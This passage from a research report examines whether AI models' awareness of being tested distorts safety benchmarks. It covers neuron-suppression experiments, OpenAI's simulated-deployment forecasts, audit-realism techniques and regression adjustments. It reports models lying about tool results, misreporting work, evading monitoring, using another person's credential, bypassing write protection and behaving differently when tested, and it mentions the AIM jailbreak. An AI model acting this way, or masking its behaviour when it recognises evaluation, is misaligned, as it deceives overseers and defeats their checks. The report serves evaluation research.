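| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the awareness text explains at most 4–10% of the fall in refusals. This share is small partly because only about 8% of the original runs mentioned a test, so it is fairer to compare the fall per run in each group. With 20,000 neurons suppressed and the refusal component preserved, refusals fell by roughly six percentage points in the runs that had mentioned a test and five in the others. These estimates from the published shares are rough, but they give little sign that losing the mention of a test had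 a large effect of its own.

The 39–47% from runs without a remark is an upper limit on the effect of silent awareness in those runs, because it also includes the effects of any other changes that suppression made. There is some evidence that silent awareness fell. Before the model had written any reasoning, suppressing 30,000 neurons lowered its score on a separate awareness probe by 1.98. Suppressing random neurons lowered the score by 1.07, so more than half of the drop would have occurred without targeting awareness.

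The weights provide further evidence of a direct link to refusal. Neurons whose output was strongly aligned with the refusal direction were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. However, only 111 of the 30,000 selected neurons were strongly aligned.

The refusal component may be part of the effect of awareness. If a neuron becomes active because the model suspects a test, and its output then makes refusal more likely, awareness has raised the refusal rate. Preserving that output would leave a real effect out of the estimate. The experiment can't rule this out. But the same neurons also influenced refusals in runs where the model stated no suspicion, and a neuron that responds to dangerous requests could support both refusal and talk of testing.

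The estimates from the two versions of the intervention are therefore best treated as a range. For 10,000 neurons, the estimated effect on refusals is 5.7 points if the refusal component counts as part of awareness and 2.4 points if it doesn't. Even the lower figure may include changes unrelated to awareness.

The three-way split comes from one model and one benchmark, and the result depends on how well the researchers identified the refusal direction. When they used a single direction from layer 44 instead of one per layer, the refusal component's share was 35% or 55%, depending on the number of neurons. The exact share is uncertain, but the study shows that a fall in refusals after steering does not prove that awareness had inflated them. Anthropic's results on misaligned behaviour have the same limitation, because a direction linked to awareness might also affect caution or suspicion of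 harmful instructions.

### Controls for a credible intervention

A random direction of equal strength is the minimum control, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. This control may be too weak, since an effect larger than the random direction's may still come from something that many meaningful directions share. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a study by Read and colleagues (2026) in which unrelated control vectors could match the effect of vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

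*SteerCheck* (2026) studies a stricter control, which averages the same prompt-pair differences as the steering vector but gives each one a random sign. For example, differences of (4, 3) and (2, 5) average to (3, 4), but flipping the sign of the second changes the average to (1, −1). The new vector comes from the same kind of text but no longer points consistently from real use to tests. Researchers should also check how closely each control resembles the original direction. With only two pairs, the random signs can flip both differences or neither, which produces the exact opposite of the original vector or the original itself, so the control still contains the direction it was meant to remove.

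Researchers also need to run the intervention on prompts that the model has little reason to suspect are tests. If steering affects behaviour only by reducing the model's recognition of tests, it should have almost no effect on these prompts. In an invented example, steering lowers refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 48% on test-like prompts and from 55% to 46% on realistic ones. Refusals fall by 12 and 9 points, so only the 3-point difference is evidence that recognition of the test played a role. The realistic requests must be as harmful as the test-like ones, and the model must refuse them often enough before steering for a fall to be measurable.

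As in cue experiments, harmless tasks show whether the intervention has changed the model's caution in general. They should include questions that only look dangerous, like those in XSTest, because if the model already answers every harmless question, the test can't detect a drop in caution.

The model must also remain as capable as before, or its failures may pass for good conduct. Feng and colleagues checked QwQ-32B on the first 100 items of three capability benchmarks. With 30,000 neurons suppressed, its scores changed as follows:

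| Benchmark | No intervention | 30,000 neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.7% | 86.2% |

These results rule out a collapse in ability, though with two runs per item they could miss a loss of a few points. Ordinary steering can fail more visibly. In pilot runs on the same model, steering all 64 layers produced incoherent text, as did steering fewer layers at four times the strength the researchers eventually used. The builder should choose the strength in such a pilot before looking at any safety scores, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to pick the setting with the most striking result.

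Finally, when the outcome is refusal, the builder should run the intervention both with and without preserving the refusal component, and report both estimates. Outcomes such as blackmail or lying may have no single direction to preserve, so the builder has to rely mainly on the realistic prompts to separate the effect of recognition from a direct effect on the behaviour.

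## Measuring behaviour in real or simulated deployment

Cue experiments and interventions both try to estimate e, the effect of recognising a test. A benchmark builder can instead bring r(test) close to r(use), which shrinks the error (r(test) − r(use)) × e however large e is. The most direct way is to score the model in real use or in test conversations that closely resemble it.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by merging code without authorisation. Because the sessions were not staged, there was no test to recognise. But such data can be collected only after release, and they are poor for comparing models because each model has different users, and a model given harder jobs has more opportunities to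 cheat.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Simulated deployment avoids both problems by having a new model write the next reply in real past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
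2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. For each known kind, have a grader model with fixed instructions label every reply. The share of replies with the label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

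The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content, fabricated facts and lying about a tool's results.

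### How test-like the replayed conversations are

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, simulated deployment and ordinary evaluations to see whether replayed conversations look like tests. The table gives the rates for real use and for two groups of alignment tests, on scheming and on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

| Measure | Real use | Alignment tests |
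|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% |
| Model reasons about how someone is overseeing it | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% |
| Separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Suppose e is 0.20 and the model says so whenever it recognises a test. At the upper end of the range for alignment tests, the score would differ from behaviour in real use by (0.268 − 0.00018) × 0.20, or about 0.054. For simulated deployment, the error would be below 0.0001. Both figures are too low if the model often recognises a test without saying so, but simulated deployment is also closer to real use than alignment tests are on the other two measures.

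The separate copy relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real use mostly involved users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing another model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The results for GPT-5.4 give some reassurance. It mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, and in 2.2 of every 100,000 in its own real use.

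### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its behaviour. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
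| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method for predicting this uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases involving disallowed content, the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulated deployment predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for challenging prompts.

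The advantage is smaller than it looks from these percentages. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties, because none of those prompts drew extremist content from any of the models. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. Across all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, it is 20, against 16 for the challenging prompts.

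Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates used as forecasts.

Williams and colleagues predicted that simulation would be more accurate than this "same rate as last time" forecast, but their main test did not support this (p = 0.66). Simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will. Simulation was also more accurate than rate estimates based on the challenging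 prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

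### Agents that use tools

The environment is harder to reproduce for agents, since one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 internal coding sessions at OpenAI.

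The simulating model could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past tool responses, and use some network services in read-only mode. A judge model then compared each simulated continuation with the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still detect differences.

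### A version for outside researchers

Only developers have recent conversations with their own products. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated rates of misbehaviour differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

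Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations were with older OpenAI models.

The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares how often the company's open-weight model Beam mentions being tested when it takes Reflection's safety tests and when it replies to WildChat prompts. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The WildChat prompts did not come from Beam's own users, and old chatbot messages are a weak baseline for tests of agents.

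In separate audits of behaviours such as resisting shutdown, Reflection discarded runs in which the model seemed aware of the evaluation. This removes obviously compromised runs but can bias comparisons between models. A model that voices more suspicion loses more runs, and its remaining runs may come from less suspicious scenarios.

### Harms too rare to sample

Ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. If a failure occurs at a rate of p per conversation, a sample of n conversations contains no example with probability:

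**(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)**

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing an example. Raising that chance to 95% requires simulating about 30 million conversations.

Comparing two models also takes large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise in the rate of a behaviour, a builder needs about 80 cases from the model with the lower rate. Fabricated facts occur at roughly 250 cases per 100,000 replies, so the builder would need about 32,000 replies from each model. For a behaviour with 5 cases per 100,000, the builder would need 1.6 million replies from each.

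Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations concern weapons, and a builder draws half the sample from them. If the model misbehaves in 0.2% of the weapons conversations and 0.001% of the others, its overall rate is 0.01 × 0.2% + 0.99 × 0.001%, or about 0.003%. The correction works only if the builder knows which conversations are risky.

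Past conversations show what people asked of the previous model, so sampling them cannot capture requests that nobody has made yet. Users may give a more capable model longer jobs and more access. This made little difference between successive GPT-5 models, but the researchers caution that the result may not hold for a model with substantially new abilities. Test builders who want to study situations that have not yet occurred have to construct them.

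### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

A constructed test can look artificial because of its environment, such as implausible tool responses, or because of the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* separates these two causes by putting real tasks into a simulated environment. It builds on Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model simulates the user and the tools for the model under test. The researchers added a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise real coding sessions by AISI staff and ran the resulting tasks in the imitation.

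When models saw a real session and a simulated one side by side, they could not reliably pick out the simulation. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The researchers then used the same environment for scenarios that gave an AI research assistant a chance to sabotage safety research. Models identified these as tests much more easily, often because the situation was sensitive or the stakes were high.

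Suspicion caused by the task does not necessarily bias the result. If the same task came up in real use, the model would presumably be suspicious there too, so r(test) would be close to r(use). But nobody knows r(use) for tasks that developers don't yet give to models. The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of its four models, but it can't show whether suspicion was the reason.

Real conversations can also look like tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked which was the evaluation. It tended to choose harmful WildChat conversations over ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro did this less.

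They also developed a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit transcript with a real one and picks the one it judges to be real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the audit, so a rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. Harmful real conversations score lower than harmless ones, so a harmful audit should be compared with real conversations that are also harmful.

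Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, this raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a similar limit. Its prompt generator made individual messages more convincing, but the plot of the audit and the harmful subject still revealed that it was a test.

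### Better scripts and real coding tools

Ahlqvist and colleagues' method for making audits more realistic, critique refinement, uses the tested model as a critic:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool's response.
2. A copy of the tested model explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy keeps whichever version looks more real.
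4. In the main experiment, the auditor did this twice for each of four drafts, and the copy then chose among the four results in a knockout tournament.

The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still identify the audit in more than nine pairs out of ten.

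The other technique improves the environment by running the tested model inside a real coding tool. Meridian Labs' *Dish* explains that the tool supplies its usual system prompt and functions, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, on 24 coding scenarios, this technique raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. It did not reduce how often models mentioned a test.

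Each model judged its own audits, so a low win rate can mean that the audit was unrealistic or that the model was good at spotting tests. An additional experiment shows how much this matters by using the same auditor on three Claude models of different strengths. The auditor used a version of critique refinement with 11 rounds. The awareness score is a judge model's rating of how clearly the tested model mentioned a test, rescaled to 0–100%.

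| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Awareness score, ordinary | Awareness score, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% | 19% | under 1% |

Refinement helped with all three models, but the gap in win rate between the weakest and the strongest grew from 63 to 72 points. If the win rate reflects how easily a model recognises a test while taking it, more realistic audits could leave r just as dependent on capability as before. The awareness scores fell almost to zero in every model, which suggests the opposite. Anyone who wants realism to weaken a benchmark's correlation with capability therefore has to measure recognition separately in strong and weak models, and in more than one way.

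### Starting from a real session

Auditors can also make a test more realistic by building it from a genuine session. Ivanov and Africa's LURE replays real agent sessions and adds one request that tests the model's alignment. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the results are nearly as realistic as genuine conversations.

A single request can't reveal behaviour that takes several turns to emerge. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) therefore cut off 100 public coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each for up to three exchanges. The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations, including one where the agent's own login credential stops working while a colleague's is in a nearby file. A judge scored only what the agent did after the cut.

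In a check on 90 of these audits, based on ten sessions, the win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that the auditor invented from scratch. None of the full 900 audits contained a definite statement that the model was being tested, and five contained an uncertain one. These win rates suggest that continuing a real situation is easier than inventing one, but ten sessions is a small sample for a claim about realism.

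The behavioural results show that a ranking of models can depend on the situation tested. Lim and Neo tested three models, and each behaved worst in a different situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used the colleague's credential, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got round a write-protected file, and Kimi K3 most often made changes when the user had only asked questions. Two benchmarks, each built on one of these situations, could show quite different capability correlations, even if no model recognised either as a test.

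### How realism changes the misconduct

Making audits more realistic changes which behaviours they elicit. Critique refinement left out the provocations behind much of GPT-5.5's misconduct, but it introduced new temptations for the other three models, whose concerning behaviour rose. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes after its reasoning had identified the problem. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done work it had not done, or gave way to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it.

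Gram is Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar's framework for auditing Gemini agents. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the sabotage it measured to almost nothing. Both changes were made together, so the drop can't be attributed to realism. The agents may have sabotaged less because the auditor encouraged it less.

Adding real materials to an audit has had mixed effects on reward hacking. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5, despite the large gain in realism. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors a real codebase and tested four combinations of auditor and target model. Two combinations showed almost no reward hacking with or without the codebase. In the other two, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a 1-to-10 scale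 when the codebase was added, although the judges rated these audits as more realistic.

If recognising the test had been suppressing misconduct, greater realism should have raised these scores. One possible reason they did not rise is that a fixed codebase leaves the auditor less freedom to construct a tempting situation. Slater and colleagues also found that the auditor's instructions can greatly affect scores. Showing auditors the abstract of a related benchmark raised reward-hacking scores without any change to the tested model. A builder should therefore check that the realistic version presents the same temptation before attributing a change in score to lower awareness.

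### Capability correlations in deployment-based scores

None of these studies calculates a capability correlation for its deployment-based scores. The OpenAI study covers only four models from one family. With four models, the standard error in Fisher's formula is 1/√(4 − 3) = 1, so even an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from −0.70 to almost 1.

A builder can include more models by giving the same WildChat conversation openings to models from many developers, so that differences between the developers' users don't affect the comparison. Common kinds of misconduct are the better starting point because rare ones produce too few cases to rank models reliably. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies would contain about five cases, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Rankings based on such counts would be mostly noise, and the capability correlation would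 be close to zero even if the underlying rates followed capability closely.

Capability would still affect these scores. A model that knows more may invent fewer facts, and one that follows instructions better may complete more harmful requests. But if the openings are representative and the model is no more suspicious than in real use, these effects also occur when people use the model. A correlation with capability would then reflect how behaviour in real use varies with capability, and the builder would have no reason to remove it.

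## Estimating how much of the correlation comes from test recognition

A benchmark builder can check whether test recognition contributes to the benchmark's correlation with capability by computing that correlation twice on the same models and tasks, once with many evaluation cues and once with few. If recognition contributes, the correlation should change. Paired prompts can provide both versions of the tasks, and simulated deployment can provide the version with few cues.

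### Why a cue effect is not enough

A cue's effect can account for some of the correlation only if it grows or shrinks with capability, so measuring it in one model isn't enough. A cue that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The table shows four invented models.

| Invented model | Few cues | Many cues, equal effect | Many cues, growing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
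| B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| D (strongest) | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with capability | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If test recognition raises every model's score by 0.20, all the scores are too high, but the correlation with capability stays at zero. Test recognition creates a perfect correlation when its effect instead rises with capability from 0.05 to 0.20.

Rank correlations are a blunt tool here, since a correlation that is already 0.9 has almost no room to rise. It helps to fit a straight line to score against capability as well. For lines fitted by least squares to the same models, the slopes add up exactly:

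**slope with many cues = slope with few cues + slope of the cue effect**

Adding cues to the benchmark that it is a test shows how much recognition could add to the correlation. To learn how much recognition already adds, the builder needs to compare the benchmark with a version that has fewer cues.

### Eight levels of cue

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to running this comparison in *Evaluation Faking*. They gave 17 models the 313 forbidden requests of StrongREJECT, each wrapped in a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character called AIM. Every model answered every request under eight conditions, for a total of 42,568 answers. The table gives the average results for the eight models with at least 32 billion parameters.

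| Added to the plain prompt | Safe answers | Stated recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 4% |
| Background on AI safety evaluation | 28% | 8% |
| Full information about the test | 60% | 50% |
| Background, and a request to consider whether this is a test | 36% | 22% |
| The same, with five ordinary user exchanges in memory | 36% | 25% |
| The same, with the five latest evaluation records in memory | 64% | 55% |
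| Ordinary exchanges, and a false hint that this is no test | 26% | 8% |
| Evaluation records, and the same false hint | 50% | 10% |

The recognition figures come from a monitor, a judge model that reads the tested model's reasoning. It labels whether the reasoning contains a claim that this is a test, a claim that it is not, or no mention of the matter, and whether the thought pushes the model towards refusing or complying. The monitor's labels matched human labels on 95% of 400 examples. That is accurate enough to detect a rise from 4% to 50%, but without added cues the eight models' rates ranged only from 0% to 12%, and differences that small could be partly monitor error.

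In another experiment, Fan and colleagues began each model's reasoning with a fixed statement that it was being evaluated. The average safety score rose by 33 points, and QwQ-32B's rose from 9% to 98%. Scores under the AIM jailbreak had far more room to improve than scores on the benchmarks where Knecht and colleagues found little effect from inserted remarks. The average increase gives no information about the capability correlation, and an intervention that pushes nearly every model towards 100% can even erase the differences between models on which a correlation depends.

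### Six Qwen models on StrongREJECT

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reports scores for six Qwen2.5 models that differ mainly in size, so they can serve as a small worked example. The last column and all the correlations and slopes that follow were calculated for this report from the paper's published scores.

| Parameters (billions) | Plain prompt | Full test information | Difference |
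|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.12 | +0.06 |
| 14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | +0.14 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.21 | +0.19 |
| 72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | +0.28 |

The rank correlation between model size and safety is −0.09 with the plain prompt and 0.43 with full information about the test. The smallest model has a suspiciously good score for its size, possibly because it can't sustain the role the jailbreak assigns and so produces nothing harmful. Without that model, the correlation rises from 0.10 with the plain prompt to 1.00 with full information. Dropping a model after seeing its score is bad practice, so any write-up should report the results with and without it.

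The differences are more convincing than the correlations because they rise at every step. If size were unrelated to the cue effect, six differences would fall in this order once in 720 times. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 0.02 to the score with the plain prompt and 0.16 with full information, so the cue effect accounts for 0.14 of the 0.16. Fan and colleagues describe the effect as negligible in models below 32 billion parameters, although the cues raise the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 0.14.

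This example is weak evidence because it includes only six models, all from one family released in 2024, and uses size as a proxy for capability. By Fisher's formula, the 95% interval around 0.43 runs from −0.59 to 0.92. The largest model also reached the top of the scale, so its true response to the cue may be stronger than 0.28.

A more serious problem is that the full-information prompt describes what the test measures and gives a refusal rate above 95% as the ideal. A model can improve its score by following this cue, whether or not it believes it is being tested. This seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-32B, where the monitor recorded a 7.6-point rise in stated recognition while safety rose by 19.2 points. Even if every additional answer with stated recognition had switched from unsafe to safe, that would explain only 7.6 points of the safety increase. The rest must come from recognition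 that the model didn't state or from the wording of the cue.

A test builder could separate test recognition from instruction-following by using four prompts. The first would contain a statement that this is a test, without indicating what counts as good. The second would contain a request for a high refusal rate, without mentioning a test. The third would contain both statements, and the fourth neither. If the effect grows with capability only when the prompt includes the desired refusal rate, the growth comes from instruction-following.

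### Other models and another benchmark

The same paper allows two further checks, one with the eight large models on StrongREJECT and one with all 17 models on SORRY-Bench, where the unsafe requests come without a jailbreak. The correlations were again calculated for this report, using model size in place of capability.

| Benchmark | Models | Plain prompt | Full test information |
|---|---|---|---|
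| StrongREJECT | 6 Qwen2.5 models | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| StrongREJECT | 8 large models | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| SORRY-Bench | All 17 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

All three correlations rise, but the results are not independent, since Qwen2.5-72B appears in every row and the last row contains all the models in the other two. A single model can also change the size of the rise considerably. Dropping Mistral Large from the SORRY-Bench calculation reduces it from 0.17 to 0.10.

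On SORRY-Bench, scores rise with model size even when the prompt contains no added cue. A tenfold increase in size adds about 0.12 to the score with the plain prompt and 0.19 with full information. The cue effect therefore accounts for about a third of the full-information slope, compared with nearly nine tenths for the Qwen models on StrongREJECT, so a builder can't apply an estimate from one benchmark to another.

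A subtler cue has a smaller effect on the correlation. The two memory conditions without the false hint differ only in whether the model sees ordinary exchanges or evaluation records, and neither prompt states an ideal refusal rate. On SORRY-Bench, the correlation with size is 0.79 with ordinary exchanges and 0.85 with evaluation records. But the cue hardly changed how often models said they were being tested, which averaged 27% in one condition and 31% in the other, so the comparison could not have revealed much about how recognition affects the correlation.

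A model that recognises more tests does not necessarily gain more from them, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. With full information on StrongREJECT, its output stated in 80% of cases that it was being tested, yet only 34% of its answers were safe. Its final answer was often harmful even when its reasoning had favoured refusal. Llama 3.3 70B's output rarely mentioned a test, and its score hardly changed. Both are large models, but the cue changed their scores less than Mistral Large's, which rose from 3% to 78%.

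The claim that reasoning models recognise more tests also needs care. The first version of the paper puts the gap at 16%, and the March 2026 revision puts it at 32.6%. The newer figure averages only two pairs of models and compares how many percentage points stated recognition rose when evaluation records replaced an empty memory. When the researchers gave the models full information instead, the gap was 18.8 points.

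### Links across 37 open models

If test recognition produces a capability correlation, models that are good at detecting tests should respond more to test cues. Nayan and colleagues compared 37 models and found little support for such a simple link between detection and behaviour.

A model's ability to pick out test transcripts correlated at −0.18 with its ability to do so when the format gave no clues, and at −0.11 with the strength of the signal in its activations. Both were among the 14 correlations that were not significant. A builder who adjusts for "awareness" would get a different adjustment depending on the measure used.

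The exception is the correlation of −0.79, by which the models that best detect tests seem to be the least swayed by framing. Size doesn't explain this correlation, which is still −0.77 after controlling for size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. A capability correlation, however, depends on whether the framing effect itself grows with size, which is a separate question.

This result points in a different direction from the Qwen pattern but doesn't refute it. Only one of the framings announced grading, so the measure captures general suggestibility as much as any reaction to a test. The largest model here also had only 32 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen model, which showed the largest cue effect, has 72 billion. Still, given the disagreement, a builder can't assume that the models best at recognizing tests have the most inflated safety scores.

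The direction of the effect also varies. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards treating prompts as evaluations, and successful attacks on HarmBench rose by 7.5 points. Steering in a random direction at the same strength lowered them by 2.5 points. Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found the same inconsistency between models, in tests that covered conformity to stereotypes as well as compliance with harmful requests. If recognition makes some strong models safer and others less safe, it can add noise to the ranking without producing any correlation with capability.

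### Why adding awareness to a regression can mislead

It is tempting to skip the second set of prompts and adjust for recognition statistically. The builder measures how often each model recognises the test, then fits:

**score = a + b × capability + c × recognition**

If b falls to zero when recognition is added to the equation, that doesn't reliably show that recognition explains the correlation, nor does an unchanged b reliably show that recognition plays no part in it.

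Noise in the recognition measure is enough to spoil the adjustment. Suppose capability affects the score only through recognition. Capability correlates with true recognition at 0.80, and recognition correlates with the score at 0.75, so capability correlates with the score at 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Now suppose that half the variance in measured recognition is error. Measured recognition then correlates with capability at 0.80 × √0.5 = 0.57 and with the score at 0.75 × √0.5 = 0.53. With every variable on a standard scale, capability's coefficient after adjustment is:

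**b = (0.60 − 0.53 × 0.57) / (1 − 0.57²) = 0.44**

The correct value is zero because the whole link comes from recognition, but the builder would conclude that about three quarters of it has other causes.

Fan and colleagues' averages show that stated recognition can be a very poor measure of test recognition. When the prompt hinted that there was no test, stated recognition was 8% with ordinary exchanges in memory and 10% with evaluation records. Safety was 26% with ordinary exchanges and 50% with evaluation records. Adjusting for stated recognition would leave nearly all of that 24-point gap unexplained, even though the conditions differed only in whether the memory contained evidence of a test. The models may have recognised the test without saying so, or they may have continued a pattern of answers from the records.

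The regression can also overstate the role of recognition. Classifying transcripts tests reading ability, so a capable model will do well at it whether or not it thinks about tests while working. Adding the classification score to the regression therefore wrongly attributes part of capability's effect to recognition. Using a single coefficient for recognition is also a problem. If the score on the disposition test is d + r × e, a single coefficient assumes that e is the same in every model, and the evidence is firmly against that.

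Few studies have enough independent models to support such an adjustment. The 37 models in Nayan and colleagues' study come from seven families, and some pairs are the same downloaded model with reasoning mode on and off. Capability and recognition also tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. If they correlate at 0.8, the standard error of each coefficient is 1.67 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

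Post-training can also make recognition and safety rise together across a mixed group of models, even if recognition has no effect on behaviour. Instruction tuning makes models better at recognising tests and usually also teaches them to refuse harmful requests.

One pair of models in Fan and colleagues' data comes close to showing this directly. DeepSeek made one of its reasoning models by training Llama 3.3 70B further on reasoning examples, so the two are the same size. On StrongREJECT with the plain prompt, the further training raised safety from 5% to 41%, but stated recognition only from 0% to 3%. With full information about the test, it raised stated recognition from 1% to 21%. The training changed both safety and recognition, but with the plain prompt, too few answers mentioned a test for stated recognition to account for most of the safety gain. On SORRY-Bench, however, the same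 training lowered the plain-prompt score from 66% to 59%.

Comparing each model's answers under different cues avoids most of these problems. The builder assigns the cues, so post-training can't be a common cause of the cue and the answer, and the calculation needs no measure of awareness. Post-training can still explain why one model reacts more strongly to the cues than another. To check this, the builder can compare cue effects between training checkpoints of the same model. The builder can also resample whole model families to estimate the uncertainty of the change in correlation.

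### When abler models do behave better

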